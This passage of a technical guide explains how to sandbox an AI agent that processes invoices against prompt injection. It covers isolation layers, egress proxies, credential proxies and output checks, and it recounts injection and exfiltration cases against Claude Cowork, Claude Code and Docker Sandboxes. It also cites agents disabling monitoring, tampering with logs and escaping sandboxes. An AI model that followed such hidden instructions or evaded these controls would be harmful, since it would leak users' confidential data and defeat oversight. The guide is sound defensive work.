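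But a confidential machine doesn't stop an agent from following a hidden instruction, so Duddu and colleagues added a monitor that checks each of the agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. They also ran the model on a graphics processor with the same hardware protection. If the company's agent instead sends invoice text to an outside model, the confidential machine protects only the copy that remains on it.

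| | What it shares with the host | What an attacker can still exploit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | A bug in the host's kernel, or careless settings | Lowest |
| Container with gVisor | The hardware, and the host's kernel behind gVisor | A bug in gVisor, followed by one in the host | A few milliseconds per connection, slower file reading |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | A bug in the monitor, or careless settings | A fraction of a second to start, more memory |
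| Confidential VM | The hardware, with its memory hidden from the host | Flaws in the processor or its firmware | Special processors, under 1 per cent for attestation in *KNOX* |

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its models. One unit of about 160 servers creates some 3 million sandboxes a day. A single server has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs without trouble, so a microVM uses roughly four times as much capacity as a container, although the two do different work. DeepSeek uses microVMs for security-sensitive tasks and containers for most programming tasks. It runs the containers inside virtual machines, so a kernel bug exposes the virtual machine's kernel and not the server's.

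An invoice company doesn't need to economise like this. If a microVM takes 0.3 seconds to boot, booting one for each of 10,000 invoices a month takes 50 minutes in total. The company should use microVMs for both the parser and the agent, and gVisor on servers that can't run them. A confidential machine is worth the extra work when the company doesn't trust the host's operator, for instance when it processes medical files on rented servers.

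No boundary is certain to hold. The comparison in *SideKernel* is about architecture, and the paper points out that security also depends on how well a product implements it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have already escaped from both virtual machines and containers by exploiting wrong settings and software bugs. Programs that share a processor can also leak information to one another through the hardware, so the most sensitive files belong on a computer that runs nothing else.

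### One machine and one context for each document

Suppose the company starts one microVM in the morning and runs 400 invoices through it. If the tenth is hostile and takes over the machine, it can affect the 390 after it without reaching the host. Park demonstrated this problem in ChatGPT's code sandbox, where a single injected instruction could remain active for the rest of the session and alter documents the user uploaded later. The sandbox reset when the session ended, but a session could last for hours.

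Each invoice therefore needs a new machine, but the operating system doesn't have to be installed 10,000 times. In Huang and colleagues' design, many machines share read-only layers containing the operating system and tools, and everything a machine writes goes into a separate layer on top. Deleting that layer removes all the changes at once. In one week, DeepSeek ran 53,590 different tasks in microVMs using only two base images.

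Cleaning up a used machine is less reliable. DeepSeek reuses containers for short calculations, and its software cleans up after each task as well as it can. This may be acceptable for DeepSeek's own exercises, but if a hostile invoice leaves behind something the software doesn't look for, it could affect later tasks. Snapshots also carry this risk. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a toolkit still in beta, can save a snapshot of a sandbox so that an agent can continue its work later. A snapshot taken after a hostile document has run preserves whatever the document changed, so the company should start every machine from an image made before any document arrived.

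The system should also set a time limit for each machine. Half of DeepSeek's microVMs last more than 15.5 minutes and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours, because each stays alive through many exchanges with the model. Processing an invoice should take a minute or two. If a machine is still running after ten minutes, the system should stop it and have someone look at the invoice.

Moving to a new machine does little if the same conversation with the model continues there, because a hostile instruction can also survive in the context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put the results of successive tool calls into one shared context, where the output of one tool could influence how the agent used the next. None had a deliberate policy for keeping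 the results apart, though some separation happened by accident when the context grew too long and the agent summarised it.

Pirch and colleagues propose isolating an agent's tool calls from one another, much as operating systems have long given each program its own memory. Each tool call would get its own context containing only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs and perhaps labels showing where each piece of text came from. They argue that this is feasible but did not find it in any of the agents they examined.

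The company can immediately begin using a new conversation for each invoice. Separating the steps within one invoice takes more work. For example, the step that matches the invoice to the order could receive only the supplier, order number, amount and account. This is similar to using one model for reading and another for acting, which needs its own design.

The agent must also run without long-term memory, or at least with memory it can only read. The agents in the study keep notes between sessions in text files, and Pirch and colleagues warn that an agent can save injected text there when it condenses its context. If it would help the invoice agent to know that a supplier writes amounts in the German format, a staff member can add that to the instructions.

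Fresh contexts don't make any single injection less likely to work, but a success then affects one invoice instead of every invoice after it.

An agent that sees one document at a time can't notice that two of them have the same invoice number, but an ordinary database query can find duplicates afterwards. Insurance claims are harder, because a claim may include a form, a doctor's report and a garage's estimate, and the answer depends on all three. The agent can extract the facts from each file separately and compare only the extracts. If it has to read several files together, the company should group files from the same sender where it can, so that a hostile sender affects only their own files.

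### Keep the original and stage the changes

Many document tasks involve both reading and editing, such as marking up a contract, filling in a claim form or updating the spreadsheet of payments due this week. The original must stay unchanged. A supplier's PDF is the company's evidence of what the supplier charged, and an agent that can overwrite it can destroy that evidence by mistake. The agent therefore gets a read-only view of the original, or of its converted form, and makes its changes in a separate copy, called the staged revision, that nobody treats as final.

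Hua and colleagues, four of whom are affiliated with the company Raycaster AI, built a workspace of this kind for their agent. They were concerned with an error that can occur without an attacker. An agent might look up what a column means in one version of a workbook, edit another version, and submit a result that doesn't match what it read. This happens easily because the agent searches extracted text but edits the actual file, and the two can become inconsistent.

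Their solution uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The workspace keeps three things in step:

- the current files, W<sub>t</sub>, which the agent edits and finally submits
- the parsed text, C<sub>t</sub>, in which every record carries the path and hash of the file version it came from
- the differences, Δ<sub>t</sub> = δ(W<sub>0</sub>, W<sub>t</sub>), between the files at the start and the files now.

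After each group of edits, the software recomputes each file's hash. If a hash has changed, it marks the text from that file as stale and parses the file again. Text from unchanged files stays in use. Suppose the invoice agent corrects a cell in the payments spreadsheet from 1.25 to 1,250. Until the file is parsed again, a search may still return 1.25, but with a warning that the figure is out of date. Without the warning, the agent could treat its own earlier mistake as correct.

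The workspace also keeps a journal of pending changes, separate from the accepted files, so a reviewer can accept the changes or roll them back. The reviewer sees the changed rows and cells in a spreadsheet, the changed lines in a text file, and the changed slides in a presentation. For formats the software can't compare, it shows the file before and after.

Such previews are the weak point because a picture of a page doesn't show comments, hidden text or the address behind a link, so alterations like those in Park's demonstration could go unnoticed. The company should also compare the extracted text and the links, outside the agent's machine. The approval should apply to one particular file hash. Otherwise the agent could change the file after the manager reads it but before the system uses it.

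The evidence for showing differences is encouraging but limited. On 57 file-editing tasks, three models scored 2.5 to 8.5 points higher when they could inspect their own changes before submitting. Hua and colleagues leave human review of those changes for later study. An agent's self-check can catch mistakes, but it offers no protection once the agent is following someone else's instructions, so a person must still decide whether to replace a file.

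A company can get much of this without a special document system. *Sandlock*, a tool that confines programs on Linux, can record all of a program's file changes, preview them, and then commit or discard them. It does not keep parsed text and indexes up to date, so the company would have to add the hashes itself.

### Files the agent must not be able to write

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the controls that NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, considers mandatory or recommended. The team wrote the list for coding agents, but it also works well for document processing.

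| Control | NVIDIA's rating | In the invoice sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block network access except to known-good places | Mandatory | The parser gets none, the agent a short list |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | The agent writes only to the staged revision |
| Block writing to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | Settings for the parser, agent and tools are read-only |
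| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Each machine sees one invoice and its order |
| Sandbox the whole application and everything it starts | Recommended | Add-ons and scripts run inside too |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A microVM for each invoice |
| Ask for approval every time an action breaks the isolation | Recommended | One approval never covers later requests |
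| Keep secrets away from the agent | Recommended | Another component adds them when needed |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that nothing accumulates | Recommended | Destroy the machine after each invoice |

A configuration file can tell a program which commands to run when it starts. If the agent can edit such a file and a program outside the sandbox reads it, that program will run the agent's commands with the program's permissions. This lets the agent act outside the sandbox without breaching it. NVIDIA wants these files protected even inside the agent's own workspace, and doesn't want users to be able to approve exceptions on request. A person may still edit the files by hand.

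Some accounting software imports every file that appears in a certain folder. An agent that can write to that folder can post entries to the accounts without a login. Write access to a shared spreadsheet template that contains macros is just as dangerous, because the macros run on the computer of whoever opens it. For every folder the agent can write to, the company should find out which outside programs read it and what they automatically do with the contents.

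NVIDIA also recommends enforcing these rules through the operating system rather than the agent's own software. The agent's software can inspect a request to run a script, but the running script can then start other programs that this software doesn't detect. The operating system's limits apply to the script and every program it starts. Asking a person to approve each action is no substitute, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

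I would change one rating for documents.

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one, which is reasonable for a programmer working mostly with familiar code. A parser that opens attachments from strangers all day is a more likely target for a kernel attack, so a company that processes invoices should treat the separate kernel as mandatory. NVIDIA also leaves users to deal with wrong or manipulated output, so none of the nine controls would stop the agent from preparing a payment to the wrong account.

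### Enforce the limits from another machine

These rules are only as secure as the place where the code that enforces them runs. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that checks access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes the input, so an attacker who takes over the processing code can switch off the access checks. The logs are exposed in the same way. Abdollahi and colleagues refer to audits of recent incidents in which agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

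Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft respond with a design that uses two confidential virtual machines. The first runs the agent and its tools, and the second, called the Airlock machine, holds the rules, credentials and log. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. It has one channel for network requests and one for files, and both lead to the Airlock machine, which checks each request before carrying it out. The hardware and its firmware isolate the two machines from each other and from the host.

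The design assumes that the attacker already controls everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and that the host may be hostile too. If the Airlock machine, the processor and the firmware remain sound, Abdollahi and colleagues promise four things:

- File and network requests stay subject to the rules after the agent's machine has fallen.
- The agent can't read the credentials directly, and the Airlock machine uses them only for approved requests.
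- The host can't read or change what passes between the two machines.
- The agent can't alter the log or prevent entries.

The Airlock machine also copies the log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so the copied entries survive even if an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well. Only the log entries for the last few seconds of file accesses and for some simple network requests could be lost. New encrypted web connections must wait until the ledger confirms their entry.

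No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so the team measured the slowdown on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board, with software imitating the missing hardware. They ran each of twelve tasks six times. The average task took 91.4 seconds, 7 per cent longer than the 85.7 seconds it took when the agent and the enforcing software shared one machine. The work done locally took 33 per cent longer, but waiting for the model made up most of the total time. The ledger added another 4 per cent, bringing the average to 95.0 seconds.

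Individual operations varied more. Moving large amounts of data between the machines was 51 to 70 per cent slower than within one machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent, but when the agent had every small write saved to disk immediately, the delay was 2.5 times the normal figure. Abdollahi and colleagues call the results an approximation and expect real hardware to do better. They didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. If processing invoices slowed as much as these tasks did, the full design would add about 26 hours of machine time to a month's 10,000 invoices, which a company could spread over several machines with no noticeable delay.

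The company can apply the principle before it has the hardware by putting the file service, the network filter and the log on a second ordinary virtual machine, and giving the agent's machine no other connection. This protects the rules and the log from an agent that has taken over its own machine, but not from an attacker who controls the host. The confidential machines add that protection.

Even the full design checks only whether a request is allowed, and Abdollahi and colleagues expressly exclude misuse of authorised services. If the rules let the agent create payments in the accounting system, and it tries to pay a fraudster €4,180 because of a forged invoice, the Airlock machine will check the request, add the credential, send it on and keep a tamper-proof record of the payment.

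## Control what leaves: network, model provider, credentials and results

The invoice agent now runs in a microVM whose only connection is to a second machine that checks each request. The agent can't change the rules on that machine. The hardest rules to write cover egress, meaning any route data can take out of the sandbox. The company can't close every route, because the agent has to send invoice text to a model and give its results to a person.

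Suppose an invoice contains hidden text that tells the agent to pass on everything it has read. The agent could try six routes. (A marker, in the last two rows, is a planted false record like the one used to check that deletion worked.)

| Route | How data could leave | Control | Sign that the control has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web requests | The agent, or a script it wrote, sends text to a website | Refuse every connection that a proxy hasn't approved | The firewall records a connection that is missing from the proxy's log |
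| Name lookups | The agent looks up a computer name with the data written into it | Give the agent's machine no lookup service | The company's name server receives a query from the agent's machine |
| Model provider's interface | The agent uploads a file to a stranger's account | Permit one function, under the company's own account | The proxy forwarded more requests than the company's account shows |
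| Links and images in the answer | The reviewer's browser loads a picture whose address contains the data | Display answers as plain text | The reviewer's browser contacts an outside site |
| Logs | Invoice text or keys end up where many people can read them | Log numbers and codes, and restrict access | A marker turns up in a log |
| Results | A note or payment reference contains data from elsewhere | Fixed fields, size limits and human release | A marker turns up in a result |

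All of these signs come from outside the agent, because the agent's own report can't be trusted once it follows someone else's instructions. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park gave an experimental agent with unrestricted internet access a Word file disguised as an actor's CV. Code hidden in the file sent data to an outside server, then made the agent report "Task complete". Logs can mislead too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when data leaves by a permitted route, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

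### Refuse everything, then permit one function

Under default denial, the network refuses any connection that isn't on an allowlist. The alternative is a blocklist of known bad addresses, which Park thinks attackers can get around by using well-known websites they have compromised. With an allowlist, nobody has to predict which website an attacker will use.

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of another machine. In the invoice sandbox it runs on the second machine and works like this:

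1. The firewall drops all traffic from the agent's machine except traffic to the proxy, whatever the protocol.
2. The agent asks the proxy for a destination by name, and the proxy compares the name with the allowlist.
3. If the list contains the name, the proxy looks up the address itself and opens the connection.
4. The proxy decrypts the agent's request and checks which function it calls, whose account it uses and how large it is.
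5. It forwards or refuses the request and records the decision.

Step 4 works only if the agent's machine accepts the proxy's own encryption certificate. Otherwise, the proxy can read little more than the name of the destination. Accepting the certificate lets the proxy read every invoice that passes through, so the second machine needs the same protection as the invoice archive.

Step 1 includes the words "whatever the protocol" because of flaws in real products. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, had an allowlist that covered web traffic but not name lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A lookup passes from server to server until it reaches one run by the domain's owner, who can then see the full name requested. A name can be up to 253 characters long, enough to hold a 22-character German bank account number.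 The flaw affects versions up to 0.32.x, according to VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution communication channel to intended endpoints*.

The product also blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, but it applied the block only when it created a network. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) reports that the block was gone after a restart. A company that tested its sandbox and later restarted the server could have had an open route without knowing it.

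Filtering by IP address alone is weak as well, because many websites can share one address. Docker mentions this problem in its release notes for version 0.54.0. The proxy should therefore filter by domain name and function, and the firewall should only block traffic that bypasses the proxy.

The allowlist also has to stay short. *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, an article on the Japanese site @IT, reports Docker's advice that denying by default with a long list of exceptions is closer to allowing by default than it looks. The invoice agent needs only one outside entry, the model provider. Developers will soon ask to add software package sites, but the team can install those packages when it builds the base image. Some of these sites also let anyone with an account upload files, so data could leave through them.

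### How a Word file got past Claude Cowork's allowlist

Even one allowed website can be too many. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen and very few websites. One was Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work.

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated how to steal files from it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The programmer Willison (2026) linked to the demonstration on 14 January in a post with the same title.

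In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. He also uploads a Word file from the internet that is presented as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. The file contains further instructions hidden in white one-point type with almost no line spacing. When he asks Cowork to analyse his documents with the skill, the agent reads the hidden text and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage. It uses an access key that the attacker wrote into the Word file, so the document goes to the attacker's account, where the attacker can open it and ask Claude about it. The stolen file contains financial figures and parts of social security numbers, and Cowork never asks the user to approve anything.

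The virtual machine was not breached, and the network filter worked as designed. The filter checked the request's destination, Anthropic's address, which was on the list. It did not check the key in the request, which determines which account receives the file. Anthropic's servers hold the accounts of all its customers, including the attacker, so a permitted domain can include recipients who are not permitted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) notes that listing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it.

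PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* calls Anthropic's weakest model. In a separate PromptArmor test, a developer uploaded a malicious guide to connecting a new AI tool, and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, sent customer records out through the same upload function. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, so its tests show that the theft was possible but not how often it would work.

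Later models resist attacks better. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. The second figure is more relevant to a company that receives invoices by email, because an attacker can send it many invoices.

Anthropic had known about the gap before Cowork existed. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found it in the Claude.ai chat service and describes it in *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He reported it on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model-safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later it said that closing the report had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope, but the gap was still open when Cowork came out.

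After PromptArmor published, Anthropic stressed the user's responsibility to watch the agent's actions. It then confirmed that it planned to update the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic has since fixed the fault. It explains how, but doesn't say when, in its article on containment, which Willison linked to on 30 May as newly published.

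### Bind the route to the company's own account

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that intercepts requests to its API and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because data could leave that way. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

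Anthropic runs this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request made by Cowork from one made by any other customer's program. The invoice company can put its proxy in a better place, on the second machine. Everything that arrives there through the agent's channel must have come from the agent, so the origin of each request is clear. The proxy also stays intact if an attacker takes over the agent's machine.

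The proxy should also delete every credential it finds in a request and insert the company's own. Stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw under October 2026 that shows why the deletion is necessary. Docker's proxy inserted the correct key but removed others only if it recognised them as its own placeholders. Code in the sandbox could put a different key in another header, and some services would then assign the request to that key's owner. The result could be the same as in Cowork, whose original proxy ignored credentials.

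The complete rule for the invoice agent allows only text-generation requests sent to one domain, through the company's account, and up to a fixed size. It blocks file storage. It should also block web search and other tools that run on the provider's servers, because the company's proxy can't monitor where those tools connect. The company can turn them off in its account settings and set the proxy to reject any request that includes them.

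Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. This lesson applies to all of these controls, so an invoice company should use an established proxy and keep its own additions small.

### Where to run the model

With this rule, a hidden instruction can still make the agent send text to the provider, but the text goes to the company's own account. The provider still receives every invoice unless the company runs the model somewhere else.

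| Place | Who could read the text | Choice of models | Work for the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's public interface | The provider, within its contract | The provider's newest | Least |
| Private endpoint at a cloud company | The cloud company and possibly the model's developer, within their contracts | Those the cloud company offers | Network and account settings |
| Confidential computing | The company alone, if the hardware protection holds | Mostly models with downloadable weights | Special processors, and checking their signed statements |
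| Own hardware | The company's own staff | Downloadable models that fit on it | Buying, running and updating everything |

A private endpoint connects the company's cloud network to the model without using the public internet. That removes a network route, but it doesn't determine how long anyone keeps the text. Only the contract does. Before sending real or masked documents to an outside model, the company should get written answers to four questions:

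- How long does the provider keep inputs and outputs, and is the period different for uploaded files, cached text and requests that its abuse filters flag?
- May it use them to train models, and does the answer apply to this product and this type of account?
- Which employees and subcontractors may read them, and in which countries?
- If the provider promises not to keep anything, does the promise cover every function the agent uses?

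The last question matters because different functions of one interface can treat data differently. A file-storage function keeps files, which is why the attacker in PromptArmor's demonstration could return later and ask about the stolen document. Terms also change, so the company should save a dated copy with the contract and check the terms again before each new stage of the project. Staff need to know that the contract covers only the company's account. If a developer pastes an invoice into a personal chat account, different terms apply and the invoice may bypass the proxy.

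Running the model on the company's own hardware removes the last outside entry from the allowlist. This usually means using a weaker model, since most developers of the strongest models don't release the weights. How much weaker depends on the task. DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, had better recall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the masking test by Palacios and colleagues, though it over-redacted more. Smaller models may also be easier to mislead. Khodayari and colleagues found that the models that followed hidden instructions most often were smaller ones.

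The company should run the same few hundred masked invoices through both kinds of model before deciding. For stationery bills, a hosted model under a good contract is probably the sensible choice. For medical and personnel files, the company should start with its own hardware or a confidential machine and use an outside provider only if the local model doesn't do the job well enough.

### Keep the key outside the sandbox

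An agent needs credentials to use the model and other services, and if it can read them, it can leak them. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One step in the prompt was to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, and here the request came from the user.

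A credential proxy keeps the real key on another machine, so the agent can't reveal it. In the method that Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, the sandbox contains only a placeholder. The agent sends a request containing the placeholder, and the proxy checks that the destination may receive the key, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. If text in an invoice tricks the agent into revealing its credentials, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

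It also makes the base image safe to copy. An image containing a key is dangerous as soon as somebody publishes it by mistake. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 images with decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, strangers used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute, the fastest in 7.86 seconds.

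Somebody tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, then left them alone for weeks. One key then received 143 requests in under a day, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves resell keys in the meantime. A company that has leaked a key should revoke it at once, even if nobody seems to be using it. Some OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody ran up charges on those.

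#### The flaw in Docker's credential proxy

A credential proxy moves the risk to the rule that decides where a key may go. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a fault in its rule for kits, which are packages of settings that define how Docker Sandboxes runs an agent and which services the agent needs. Third parties can publish kits, and developers approve the domains to which each kit may send a key.

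The Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, relaying a BleepingComputer report, says Docker recorded the approved domains but didn't compare the destination with them on later runs. It checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. If an update to the kit named an attacker's server as the destination, the proxy would send the real key there without requiring new approval. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that the proxy had added a key.

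Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the fault, which affected 13 services in versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. PCQuest adds that the demonstration used a test credential for Anthropic and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.55.0 checks each destination against the approved domains, separately for keys and sign-in tokens. It treats an approval that names no domain as missing.

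The attack in this scenario comes in through a settings update, and the agent never leaves its sandbox or sees the key. The invoice company should therefore pin the version of every kit or add-on it uses and compare the new settings with the current ones before installing an update. It should also keep its own list of which key may go to which domain, stored where no update can change it. The proxy's log should record which credential the proxy added, if any, but never the credential itself.

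#### What a credential proxy can't prevent

Even a faultless proxy leaves several gaps, most of which Docker describes in its own documentation:

- The agent can use a key that it can't read. If the proxy adds the key to every permitted request, a hijacked agent can make any permitted request with it.
- A service may repeat the key in its reply, for instance in an error message. For some secrets, Docker's proxy searches replies and masks what it finds, but it can miss a key that the service has split across several fields.
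- The proxy inserts keys only into encrypted requests. On unencrypted ones it also leaves in place any credential that the agent has supplied, so the company should refuse unencrypted requests altogether.
- On Linux servers without a desktop password store, Docker keeps the keys in an ordinary file. Anyone who can read the file has the keys.

The first gap is the most serious. Because of it, each key should have as few permissions as possible, and a spending limit where the service offers one. Anthropic gives each Cowork machine a single-session token with reduced permissions and can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. In the invoice sandbox, the keys for the accounting and email systems should work only on their stand-ins. Permissions for the live systems can be decided later.

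### Displayed answers and logs

A reviewer outside the sandbox eventually reads the agent's answer, usually in a web page. If the page displays formatted text, the answer can include an image, which the reviewer's browser will load from whatever address the answer gives. That address can contain an account number, just as a name lookup can. The request comes from the reviewer's computer, so it does not pass through the sandbox's proxy. The Grafana assistant sent out financial data this way in Noma's demonstration.

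Displaying the answer as plain text closes the route. The review page can also stop the browser from loading anything from other sites, which protects the company if someone later turns formatting back on. Links are less dangerous because somebody has to click on them, but a reviewer may well click one labeled "view original invoice". The page should provide its own link to the original and show any address in the answer as plain text.

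The sandbox needs a way to export logs because isolation also prevents the company's own security staff from seeing what happens inside. When customers asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine blocked it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Detailed logs tend to collect secrets accidentally. In 2025, Docker fixed one flaw that wrote sensitive settings to its desktop program's diagnostic logs and another that included expired access tokens in the files users send for support. The invoice company should therefore log document numbers, tool names, sizes and decisions by default. It should keep full text in a separate store that only a few developers can open and that the system empties after a few days. A script should search support files for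 markers before anyone sends them to a vendor.

Hostile text in a log can also do damage again if an agent reads it. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt that had worked in an internal chat, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. They added a unique string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. An invoice company that finds a hidden instruction should put the document's number in the error report instead of copying the text.

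### Check the results before release

The last way data can leave is through the system's intended output. A 500-character note to the manager has room for 22 German account numbers. Most managers would notice those, but fewer would notice an odd payment reference. In production, that reference goes to the supplier with the money. A European bank transfer allows 140 characters for the reference, enough for six account numbers. A fraudulent supplier could use hidden text to ask for other suppliers' details and receive them on its bank statement.

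For this reason the agent should return a record with fixed fields, which an ordinary program checks:

- The supplier number and order number must exist in the accounting system.
- The amount must appear somewhere in the invoice's text, allowing for different number formats.
- The field for the bank account contains only "matches our record" or "differs".
- The status is one of a few codes, such as "ready", "credit note" or "ask a clerk".

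The program builds the payment reference from the invoice number, after checking its length and characters. The agent could hide little data in these fields. Its choice among five status codes conveys at most 2.3 bits per invoice, and the 18 digits that identify a German bank and account contain about 60 bits, so sending one account number through the codes would take 26 invoices. Starting a new machine for each invoice makes even that difficult, because the agent keeps no data from one invoice to the next.

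Summaries of contracts or medical files need free text, so fixed fields can't replace them. The company can limit a summary's length and require a page reference for each statement. It can also show the summary only to people who are already allowed to read the original, so that any sensitive details copied into it don't reach anyone new.

The next check is a search for markers, which works well for careless copying, such as an error report with half an invoice in it, but poorly against someone who disguises the data. Docker's filter for returned keys looks for the original value and three common encodings, but Docker says it can't guarantee that the filter will find every key. A search for markers should cover at least the same encodings. Finding a marker proves a leak, but data can still leak without the search detecting it.

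Staff at trusted research environments have long experience with the final step, human release. Researchers there analyse confidential health or tax records on machines from which they can't copy anything, and staff inspect each table or chart before it leaves, looking for figures that describe very few people. If a table shows one patient aged over 100 in a small town, staff may ask the researcher to merge the age groups.

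The company can treat its test reports the same way. A table showing that 14 of 20 errors came from one supplier of laboratory glass may identify that supplier even without a name. The method doesn't work for prepared payments, because each one has to describe a single supplier. Output checkers in research also guard mainly against careless researchers, but an attacker may have influenced the agent's output to deceive the checker. The checker should therefore see the output only as plain characters, next to the original document.

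People can't inspect everything carefully. Users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw and, according to Anthropic, became less attentive as they got more of them. Checking 10,000 invoices a month for 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. During the test, nobody needs to check every invoice, because the prepared payments go to a stand-in and only error rates, reports and a few examples have to leave the sandbox. One person who didn't build the agent can read all of those.

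## Replace the business systems with stand-ins and check that nothing real is reachable

The invoice agent can now read an invoice and consult a model, but it can't look up an order or prepare a payment without an accounting system. To test the whole task, the company needs a stand-in for every system the agent will use. The tools' names, descriptions and permitted values should be the same as in production, because simplifying a tool for the test could change how the agent behaves. Only the address behind each tool and the key that the credential proxy adds should differ.

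### Mocks, recordings, test tenants and database copies

A mock service is a small program that accepts the same requests as the real system and returns answers that a developer wrote in advance. A request for order 7731 might return an order for 400 boxes of paper at €10.45 each, €4,180 in total. Mocks are quick to build, and they contain nothing confidential if the developer invents the answers. They can also produce rare faults on demand, such as a "too many requests" error on every tenth call. But a mock reproduces only behaviour that its developer thought of. A mock with fixed answers also doesn't store anything, so an agent that creates a payment and then looks it up won't find it and may pay again.

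Replay uses real replies from the accounting system. A recorder stores the requests that existing software sends, together with the replies, and the stand-in returns a stored reply when the same request comes in again. This captures undocumented behavior, such as an empty field where there should be a date. But an agent seldom makes the same calls twice. If it sends a request that wasn't recorded, the stand-in has no matching reply, and returning the closest one would give the agent the answer to a different request. Replay is therefore best for repeating a single step, for instance after a change of model. Recordings contain real supplier data and often the login keys sent with each request, so the team has to delete the keys and mask the rest.

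Many accounting systems run on the vendor's servers, where each customer has a separate area called a tenant. Some vendors also offer a test tenant, which runs the real software with test data. There, the agent encounters the real validation rules and permission errors, provided that someone has copied over the company's settings and user roles. However, the test tenant is outside the sandbox, so the proxy's allowlist must include it. If the test and live tenants share a domain, only the account in the request distinguishes a test payment from a real one, so the proxy must check the account too. The vendor's software may also send real emails if the test data include real addresses.

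The company can instead restore a backup of its accounting database, along with the accounting software, on an isolated machine. A backup reproduces the flaws in old records, such as duplicate suppliers or an order mistakenly left open since 2019, better than any other stand-in. It also brings in the most confidential data, and without a deletion date it becomes another Digi database. A backup can also contain live settings, such as the key for the bank connection, the mail server's address and a list of scheduled jobs. When the restored system starts, it may try to send every reminder that was queued when the backup was made. The team should first start it on a network with no outside connections, then remove the keys, switch off the jobs and mask the records.

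| | Permission errors | Other users and concurrent edits | Rate limits | Stale records | Confidential data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mock with fixed answers | Only those the developer adds | Only if scripted | Only if scripted | Only invented ones | None, if the answers are invented |
| Replayed traffic | Those in the recording | Only their traces in old replies | Those in the recording | Those in the recording | Everything recorded, including keys |
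| Vendor's test tenant | Real, if someone copies the roles | Only if testers create them | Real, but perhaps not the live limits | Few, because the data are new | Whatever the company loads |
| Restored database copy | Real, if the software and roles match | Only if testers create them | Only those built into the copied software | Real, up to the backup date | Everything, including stored keys |

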